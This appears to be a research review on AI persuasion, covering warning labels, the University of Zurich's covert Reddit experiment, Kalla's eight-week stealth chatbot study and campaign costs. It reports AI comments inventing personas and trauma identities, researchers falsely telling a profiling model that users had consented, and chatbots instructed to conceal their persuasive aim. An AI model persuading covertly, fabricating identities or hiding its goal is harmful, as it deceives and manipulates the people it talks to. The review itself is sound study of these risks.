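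On this evidence, a source label offers little protection, though it is worth having for the sake of honesty. The experiments had mixed results on whether a label slightly raises or lowers persuasion, and in all of them people who knew they were dealing with an AI still changed their minds.

### Disclosing the aim

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue people out of conspiracy theories and told 132 of them beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell, and not significantly less than among the 333 people in the standard version. Presenting the exchange as a debate made no clear difference either, though under Tomaino's theory it might have made people argue back. The effect dropped substantially only when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoning. With groups of this size, the researchers would probably have detected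 a halving of the effect but could have missed a smaller reduction.

These people had little need for protection, because the chatbot was giving them evidence against a theory that was probably false. Telling people the chatbot's aim might be more useful when it selects facts to mislead, because they would then have a reason to ask what it had left out.

### A warning that worked

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested that case more directly. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models may present information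 selectively and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the model was instructed to argue.

The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter than a half. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is itself very uncertain (anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3). The warning clearly helped, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the 48% figure suggests.

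Disclosing the model's actual aim added almost nothing to the effect of a general warning. In the second experiment, the general warning cut opinion change by 3.2 points, and the warning that also disclosed the aim cut it by 3.5. One likely reason is that the chatbot's side was obvious within a reply or two. In the book shop, "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on sales, even though the steering was harder to see and shoppers had more to learn from disclosure.

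It is unclear why a warning helped these people but not writers using a biased autocomplete. The smaller groups in the writing experiment may be part of the reason. The setting may also matter, because someone who has been warned about a chatbot can treat its replies as one side of an argument, and it is harder to do that with a suggestion that completes one's own sentence. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning immediately before a single conversation. A permanent notice under the chat box would probably become less effective as people stopped reading it.

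Warnings could also make people distrust AI that deserves to be believed. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust. They estimated a fall of 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval that extended to a fall of 2.4. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed one of their misconceptions with a chatbot, and the stronger of two treatments lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD. If the standard deviation was 25 points, that is a fall of 2.5 points, so the two results are close to compatible and the loss of trust is probably small. The harm to accuracy may be larger, because people who discount a chatbot's corrections are more likely to stay mistaken.

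## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to persuade people who, unlike the participants in the label experiments, had not agreed to take part in a study. The researchers posted AI-written comments in a popular Reddit forum, passed them off as the work of human users, and told the forum's moderators only afterwards. They later decided not to publish, so the main record of their results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract (a short research summary) without authors' names. In it they report that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

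### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has almost 4 million members. People post an opinion for others to argue against, and the rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of it. A poster who reconsiders or modifies their view because of a comment gives the comment a delta.

The researchers used a language model to discard posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which their models lacked. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty. The generic version received only the post's title and text, while the personalised version also received a profile of the poster. For the community-style version, the researchers further trained GPT-4o on earlier comments that had earned deltas.

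To make the profiles, another model read each poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which suggested clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of retirement. The researchers also told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", which was false. They may have added this to stop the model from refusing.

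The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. For the generic and personalised versions, the researchers used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Another model then judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the winner appeared under one of the researchers' accounts after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted.

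This review allowed many contentious comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a domestic violence shelter worker. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

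### The results

| | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Frequent commenters with a lower rate | Experts with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-style AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The last two columns compare the AI with individual people. Frequent commenters had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were frequent commenters who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

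The experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people helped. With about 160 posts in each group, the 1.2-point gap between the personalised and generic versions could easily be chance. The true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the generic version to about 9 in favour of the personalised one.

The community-style version probably did worse than the generic one, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Its training may not be the reason, because it used only GPT-4o, while the generic version used three models.

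### The deleted posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478. They dropped the other 583, or 55%, because the posts had since been deleted. This could make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A poster who found the replies unconvincing or hostile might well delete the post, so the remaining posts may come disproportionately from people who were willing to be persuaded.

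If the three groups were the same size, each had about 159 posts, and the published rates imply that about 29, 27 and 14 of them earned a delta. That is about 70 posts in total, or 14.6% of the 478. If every dropped post counts as a failure, the rate across all 1,061 posts falls to about 6.6%. Both percentages are approximate because the researchers did not publish the group sizes.

Even 6.6% is about 2.4 times the human rate of 2.7%. But that comparison is fair only if the human rate also includes comments on deleted posts, and the researchers don't say whether it does. If it doesn't, the comparable AI rate is 14.6%, more than five times the human rate. The deleted posts could therefore account for about two-thirds of the AI's lead in percentage points, or for none of it.

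Losing over half the posts is unusual in research on this forum. *I understand your perspective* (2026) used a standard collection of r/changemyview discussions from before 2016. Removing deleted, incomplete and very short entries reduced it from 20,626 posts to 20,151, a loss of 2%. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, because the collection may have missed posts that disappeared before it was gathered, and the forum has changed since. The Zurich researchers could have eased the worry by publishing how many posts disappeared from each group and from the posts they had left alone.

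### Conflicting counts

Press reports and later research give different totals for the experiment. In the Washington Post article *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho reports that the researchers launched 34 accounts, 13 of which were still visible to other users after two weeks. With Reddit's permission, the moderators later released an archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*

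| Source | Accounts | Comments | Discussions | Deltas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Not given | Not given | 1,061, with 478 analysed | About 70 (calculated above) |
| Ho | 34, later 13 | About 1,700 | Not given | Not given |
| The Decoder | Not given | 1,783 | Not given | 137 |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | 33 | 1,532 | 1,515 | 6 to 12 per account |

Most of these figures can be reconciled. The archive covers 33 accounts because it includes accounts that Reddit soon hid, while reports of 13 count only those that stayed visible. Thirteen accounts with 6 to 12 deltas each would have 78 to 156 in total, a range that includes 137. The researchers told the forum that the 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the combined average for all 13, because it amounts to 1,200 to 1,800 comments over four months.

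It is less clear why the archive covers 1,515 discussions when the researchers reported 1,061. They wrote the abstract while the experiment was "still ongoing", and they may have left out comments that posters couldn't see because the accounts were hidden. Jaidka and Ahmed also list five subreddits (Reddit forums) in their data, so some comments may have appeared elsewhere. The archive has almost exactly one comment per discussion, so the highest comment total, 1,783, may include follow-up replies that the archive lacks.

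The total of 137 deltas is about twice the 70 that the published rates imply, so roughly half of the deltas came from outside the 478 analysed posts. Some of them probably came from the deleted posts that the researchers dropped, in which case 6.6% is too low. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, nearly three times the human rate, although the 1,783 probably include comments from hidden accounts that had no chance of earning a delta.

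### Comparing AI comments with human ones

The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but they did not randomize whether an AI or a human commented. Only the comparisons between versions are therefore experimental. The comparison between AI and human comments, which made the headlines, is observational, and the two groups differed in many ways.

The AI and human comments differed in the effort behind them. Each AI comment was the one that another model chose as the best of 16 drafts, while the human average includes comments that people wrote quickly. A fairer comparison would be with a person who wrote several drafts and had a friend choose one. Still, someone running a covert campaign could select drafts just as easily, so the result is informative about what such a campaign could do. It is less informative about how persuasive a chatbot's first answer is.

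The comparison with experts partly answers this objection, since people who have earned 30 deltas presumably try hard. The researchers also found that the AI kept its lead when they accounted for how soon each comment appeared, so its quick replies don't explain the result. They counted a person's direct reply as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, even if a different comment had earned the delta, which favored the human commenters.

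The AI could also invent personal experiences, which honest people cannot do. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes a planned instruction that forbade lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". In one comment, the AI invented a wife, her parents' emigration from El Salvador, and the family's views on immigration. Willison points out that the experiment may only show that debaters who can invent a life story beat debaters who stick to their own, whether the comments are written by a human or an AI. People on Reddit lie too, but probably less readily than an AI that is allowed to.

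A better test would have compared an AI that could invent personas with one that could not. The researchers' three versions don't allow this comparison, because permission to invent personas seems not to have been limited to one of them.

It is also unclear how many of the posters would have changed their minds anyway. Old discussions in the collection used for *I understand your perspective* averaged 59 comments, including replies to replies. If several people make the same good point, the poster may give a delta to whoever makes it first. The AI could have collected deltas that would otherwise have gone to people, without changing more minds overall. To check, the researchers could have left some posts without an AI comment and compared how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anybody.

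Some of the forum's other users may also have been bots or had help from AI. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison assumes nobody else in the forum was using AI to sharpen their arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed report that forum members objected that the researchers couldn't verify whether the posters they had persuaded were bots.

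The general finding is still plausible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that it matches laboratory results, in which AI is more persuasive than most people. But the figure of three to six times depends too much on the choice of comparison to apply elsewhere.

### What a delta records

People go to r/changemyview because they are willing to hear the other side. They choose the topic, they have time to discuss it, and the forum rewards them socially for admitting they were wrong. A comment that persuades them might not persuade someone who came across it under a news story. The experiment is more realistic than a laboratory study in that its participants cared enough about a question to raise it themselves, but it is probably less representative of people who don't want to argue.

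A delta can also indicate very little change of mind. The researchers illustrate the system with a discussion in which someone proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. One commenter argued that unequal pay would breed resentment among teachers. The poster awarded a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, but did not say that they had given up the proposal. The poster also gave a delta to a commenter who suggested raising pay for all teachers, this time adopting part of a new position, yet the results count both deltas equally.

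Posters presumably award some deltas to human commenters out of politeness too, so politeness inflates both rates. It would exaggerate the AI's lead only if posters were more likely to award polite deltas to the AI's comments, for instance because these were longer or acknowledged the poster's point. Jaidka and Ahmed found some agreement or concession in 72.6% of the comments they coded, but the archive can't show whether those comments earned more deltas.

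These posters were unaware only of the comments' source. They knew that anyone who replied was trying to change their mind, because they had asked for it. They also had to notice the effect for it to be counted, since a delta is a public statement that one's view has changed. A comment would appear in the data as a failure if it changed a poster's mind without the poster realising, or if it convinced hundreds of silent readers but not the poster. The experiment therefore can't measure influence that goes entirely unnoticed. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought.

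### Whether anybody noticed

The researchers write that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments posted from the researchers' accounts. This fits other studies' findings that people are poor at recognising AI text. The comments also earned the accounts more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

Reddit's own systems were better than its users at detecting the accounts. According to Ho, the researchers said that 21 of their 34 accounts were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, meaning that the accounts could still view the forum but other people couldn't see what they posted. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment. These may be the same accounts, since 21 is a majority of 34.

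Neither statement gives the reason for the bans. A spam filter can flag a group of new accounts that all start posting at once, regardless of what they write, so Reddit may have spotted suspicious behaviour without recognising any AI text. After Reddit caught the first 21 accounts, the other 13 kept posting for months. Because these 13 had passed Reddit's filters, they may also have looked less suspicious to readers.

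The researchers know only that no user objected openly, which does not establish that nobody suspected a bot. Someone who did could have ignored the comment or reported it privately, and nobody surveyed posters about whom they thought they had been talking to. Most posters also saw just one comment from the experiment, so they had little evidence to judge by, whereas Reddit could see every comment an account made, when it made them, and whether other accounts behaved the same way.

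### What the AI comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the tactics in each of the 1,532 released comments. It found references to people's identities in 67.2% of them. The AI that wrote the comments adopted an identity in 42.9% of them, by claiming in the first person to belong to a group, have a profession or have lived through something. It "targeted" an identity in 46.1%, so about 22% of the comments did both.

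The 46.1% figure for targeting may overstate how often the AI tailored its comments to the person reading them. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to the other person's characteristics, but their examples include a comment that mentions "teenagers" and another that mentions "American tourists". These comments may just discuss the topic of the post. The 42.9% figure is better defined and more troubling, because an AI has no profession or past, so every claim to have one was false.

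The archive doesn't show which version of the AI, or which model, wrote each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed can't compare the personalised version with the others. They found invented identities in 42.9% of the comments. If each version wrote about a third of the comments, the personalised version could account for at most 33 of those 42.9 percentage points, even if it invented an identity every time. The other versions must then have invented some identities too, so The Decoder's suggestion that the AI invented them as part of personalisation can't be the whole explanation.

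The AI disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93.3% of comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed contrast with a much lower human rate from earlier research. However, the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the post, so an archive that consists almost entirely of one comment per discussion would be full of disagreement whoever had written it.

The AI's use of authority is more distinctive. It referred to outside sources such as laws or research in 74.8% of comments and to personal experience in 64.7%. In earlier samples of human counter-arguments from the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed call this difference the AI's signature, although they have yet to compare the AI's comments with human comments from the same discussions. If that comparison shows the same difference, a platform could look for it across many comments, but a reader could not detect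 it from a single comment.

They also labelled cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common cue, found in 43.8% of comments, was a vivid case used as evidence that something happens often. Their table shows confirmation bias in only 24.4% of comments, behind four other biases, although the paper's summary particularly emphasises it.

Two people reviewed the model's labels for mental shortcuts on 400 examples and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. The researchers had used the same examples to improve the model's instructions, so its accuracy on new comments is probably lower. They also looked over the identity labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. The archive doesn't link tactics to deltas, so we can't tell from it whether the common tactics were effective. In Akbulut and colleagues' study of Gemini, more manipulative cues on public policy were not associated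 with significantly more persuasion.

### The dispute over ethics

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment, in what they called a disclosure step. The Atlantic reports that one moderator thought the researchers were surprised by the hostile response. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but they refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April and published the names of the accounts used in it.

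The moderators had already complained to the university. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected especially to the profiling and to the false claims of trauma. They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They thought publishing the study would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

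Reddit sided with the moderators. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit also banned all the accounts.

The researchers replied that people who know they are in a persuasion study don't behave like people facing a real covert campaign, so "an unaware setting was necessary". They had chosen a forum where people ask for counter-arguments, and their comments were a tiny share of the roughly 7,000 posted there each day. They said they had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the comment about killing disabled people.

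The researchers also said that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach. But the university said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the committee had no power to reject the study. The moderators said the researchers had moved to personalised arguments without a further review.

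After the complaint, the university gave the project's leader a formal warning. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university still told the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were "minimal" and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. After the experiment became public, the university said its committee would adopt a stricter process and coordinate with online communities before such studies.

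In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the usual conditions for research without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the downsides. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a study in a school requires the school's permission. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen it.

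By these standards, the researchers' strongest argument justifies only part of what they did. An experiment on unnoticed sources has to hide the source, and researchers can't learn from a downloaded archive how a real poster would respond. But such an experiment doesn't need invented rape survivors or profiles of people's ethnicity and politics. The generic version, which used no profiles, did about as well as the personalised one, so the researchers could have learned nearly as much while intruding less.

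The damage to the forum is harder to measure. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated but believed the researchers were "well-meaning". One of the researchers wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

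Within days of the disclosure, the researchers apologised, said they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data. The moderators had asked for this, but it also means outsiders can't check the rates. The archive preserves the comments but doesn't show which group each one belonged to, which posts the researchers dropped, or how they calculated the human average.

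## Whether laboratory effects survive in ordinary life

The Reddit posters in the Zurich experiment had asked for counter-arguments, and participants in most laboratory studies agree to read whatever appears on the screen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and observe that most research on AI persuasion examines it. In ordinary life, people can ignore a campaign's text message, or use a chatbot every day for months without mentioning politics. AI's influence on them depends on both how often they encounter its arguments and how persuasive those arguments are.

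### Persuasion when people have to listen

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, led the largest experiments on openly argued AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. Afterwards, their agreement with that position was about 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than in a control group that had no such conversation. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more in conversation than through a single written message, an advantage of 41%, which implies that the message alone moved them by about 7 points.

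According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, including more facts in their answers made the biggest difference to how well models persuaded people. Extra training aimed at persuasion helped more than using a bigger model. Tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics did little, and profiling seems to have done little on Reddit either.

Preferences between candidates are harder to shift. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on average, and Harris supporters just over two points towards Trump. The larger shift is about four times the average effect of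 the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, PsyPost reports, the effect fell by more than half.

These studies compared AI with no persuasion, a written message or an advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg's 2026 study of 18,978 text conversations, compared AI with skilled debaters and canvassers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing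 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were coached for about eight hours using the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. This narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

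The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views shifted. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor.

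Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Someone can therefore know that a chatbot is arguing with her and still not recognize when its claims are false.

The AI also changed behaviour. Compared with a control group, people who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. But a system that is good at changing opinions isn't always good at changing behaviour. The researchers cite earlier work in which effects on opinions and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

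Laboratory studies of "overt" AI persuasion can still hide the chatbot's goal from participants. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reused Hackenburg's 2025 instructions, which tell the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Participants can see which side the chatbot is on once it starts arguing, but not that it has been instructed to persuade them. When the researchers showed some participants the instructions before the conversation, including the order to conceal the goal, the chatbot persuaded them less. So part of the standard laboratory effects already comes from hiding the goal.

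### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyone in those experiments discussed the issue because the researchers had arranged it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up naturally. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale University, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

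| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 1 pp |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 pp |

One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. On a 0–100 slider with a spread of 25 points, the overt effect would be 9 points and the covert effect less than 1 point. The overt figure is close to what Hackenburg's 2025 experiments found.

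The covert effect may be zero. If each group had about 1,050 people, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. On that rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.12 SD. The top of that range is a third of the overt effect, so the covert effect is clearly smaller.

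In the third group, a single conversation moved people from the same pool by 21 percentage points, so many of them were open to argument. The covert chatbot therefore failed for some reason other than participants' firm opinions on the policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The laboratory results still measure what happens to people who hear the whole argument. They exaggerate the danger only if we assume that everyone will hear it.

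### Few exposures or weak arguments

A small average effect can mean that the arguments worked well on a few people or that they barely worked on anyone. The table uses invented figures to show three ways of getting Kalla's result.

| | Participants who raise the policy | Average shift among them | Average shift in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but strong | 10% | 0.34 SD | 0.034 SD |
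| In between | 40% | 0.085 SD | 0.034 SD |
| Common but weak | 100% | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD |

In the first row, covert persuasion is nearly as powerful as overt persuasion, and most people are unaffected only because they never mention the policy. A chatbot would have a much larger effect if it steered conversations towards the policy, or if its aim concerned something people ask about every day. In the last row, covert arguments are weak however often people hear them, so an operator who wants to change minds has to argue openly.

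Some of the gap probably comes from forgetting. The overt conversation took place after the eight weeks, whereas people could have come across the covert arguments at any time during them. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and their effect faded at that rate, about half of it would have remained at the end. Forgetting could therefore explain a twofold difference but not a tenfold one.

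Concealment probably weakened the arguments as well. In the book shop experiment, a chatbot that had to hide its intent was about half as effective as one that promoted books openly. A covert political argument also has to fit inside an answer to the user's question, and someone who wants help with a budget spreadsheet will not read 37 claims about tariffs.

An argument with fewer claims can still persuade. The AI that Hackenburg limited to about 12 claims still moved people as far as the coached debaters did, or roughly 70% as far as it did at full speed. In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues tried a version of the chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counter-arguments but was not told to persuade. Belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard version. Another version wrote replies about half as long and made a third fewer claims,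 and its effect was not clearly smaller either. A chatbot can evidently change minds without sounding like an advocate, at least when it has good evidence and the user is already discussing the subject.

If concealment halved the overt effect and fading halved it again, one full conversation about the policy would have moved a person by about 0.09 SD. That would produce Kalla's average of 0.034 SD if about four in ten participants had such a conversation and the rest never raised the subject. The halvings come from other settings, one of them a book shop, so this estimate shows only that covert arguments could be strong even though the average effect was small. Low exposure seems the likelier explanation for most of the gap, since most people don't open a chatbot to discuss economic policy.

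Counting how often the policy came up in each person's conversations would help to show whether the covert chatbot's effect is limited by too little discussion of the policy or by concealment itself. But people who often talk about economic policy probably know more about it and may be harder to persuade, so comparing them with people who never raised it would not be a fair test. A better design would randomly ask some users of the covert chatbot to discuss the policy with it. If their views moved nearly as far as those of people in an overt conversation, the limit would be too little discussion, whereas hardly any movement would mean that concealment limits the effect.

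Participants may also have noticed that the chatbot kept taking the other side. If some did and resisted it, their resistance contributed to the small average effect, and such resistance would reduce the effect in ordinary life too.

### Why campaigns change few votes

Kalla's result resembles earlier findings about political campaigns. In 2018, Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade some people when they made contact long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect then faded. Contact also worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label.

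In research published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average effects were small, even though the researchers put the advertisements directly in front of people. The effects varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which party the viewer supported. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 studies by Lin and by Hackenburg, puts the realistic effect of political advertising at under one percentage point of the vote and describes AI persuasion as operating on a different scale.

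A conversation with AI does seem to be more persuasive than an advertisement, but it still faces the obstacles that make campaigns weak, the first of which is getting people's attention. David Rand, one of the researchers on the *Nature* study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them, which the article calls "a high bar to clear". According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Paid participants in Hackenburg's 2026 study, by contrast, typically spent 14 minutes in the conversation.

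Voters also hear from both sides, whereas a participant in an experiment hears one case for a quarter of an hour and answers the question straight away. A voter who hears the same case during a campaign will see the other party's advertisements that evening and may argue about it with her family at the weekend. AI doesn't much change this as long as both parties can use it.

Persuasion also fades as people forget or drift back to their earlier views. Voters in Lin's study kept about a third of their shift when the researchers contacted them again weeks later. In Hackenburg's 2026 study, most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A campaign can avoid some of this fading by sending its messages in the last week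 before the vote, but its opponents will be doing the same.

#### The cost of persuading a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem of attention as a monetary cost. It follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating receiving a message from accepting it. A laboratory experiment measures acceptance and assumes reception, so Chen and colleagues added a simulation of a real campaign to their two survey experiments.

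PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher giving personal reasons for supporting an immigration policy. Others chatted about the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human in one group and said it was an AI in another. A fourth group watched an unrelated video. The researchers asked for participants' opinions immediately afterward and again five weeks later.

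Simon reports the researchers' estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot persuades a voter for between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That saving of a quarter to a half would help a campaign but will not transform elections. The cost of persuading a voter is the cost of getting one attentive listener divided by the share of listeners who change their minds. If a listener costs $5 and one in ten is persuaded, each persuaded voter costs $50. AI has made the writing almost free and has raised the share who are persuaded, but most of the cost of a listener is getting someone to reply.

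Newer models are more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the cost may have fallen since. The estimate also applies only to a campaign that has to find voters. A company whose chatbot people already use pays nothing extra to reach them.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterms of November 2026 and found none, though we might expect some if AI can beat champion debaters. He writes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

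This evidence is weaker than it looks. It concerns advertisements that AI helped to make, while the laboratory results that Tadepalli wants to test come mostly from conversations. If AI-generated advertisements work about as well as ordinary ones, they shift the vote by less than one point, and a four-point polling error could easily hide that. Republicans might also have done slightly worse without them. An election has no control group, so its result can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

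Text messages are a better test, because some campaigns used chatbots that could hold a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them to text voters before the election. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds.

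Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign targeting 100,000 voters would get replies from 1,700, of whom 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If one in ten of those who replied changed their vote, the campaign would gain 170 votes, or 0.17% of the people it targeted. That assumption is generous, given that the American voters in Lin's study moved only two to four points on a preference scale.

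Simon reaches a similar view for different reasons. He accepts that AI persuasion is real, but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli's low reply rate illustrates the difficulty of getting attention, and it is more convincing than his argument from the polls.

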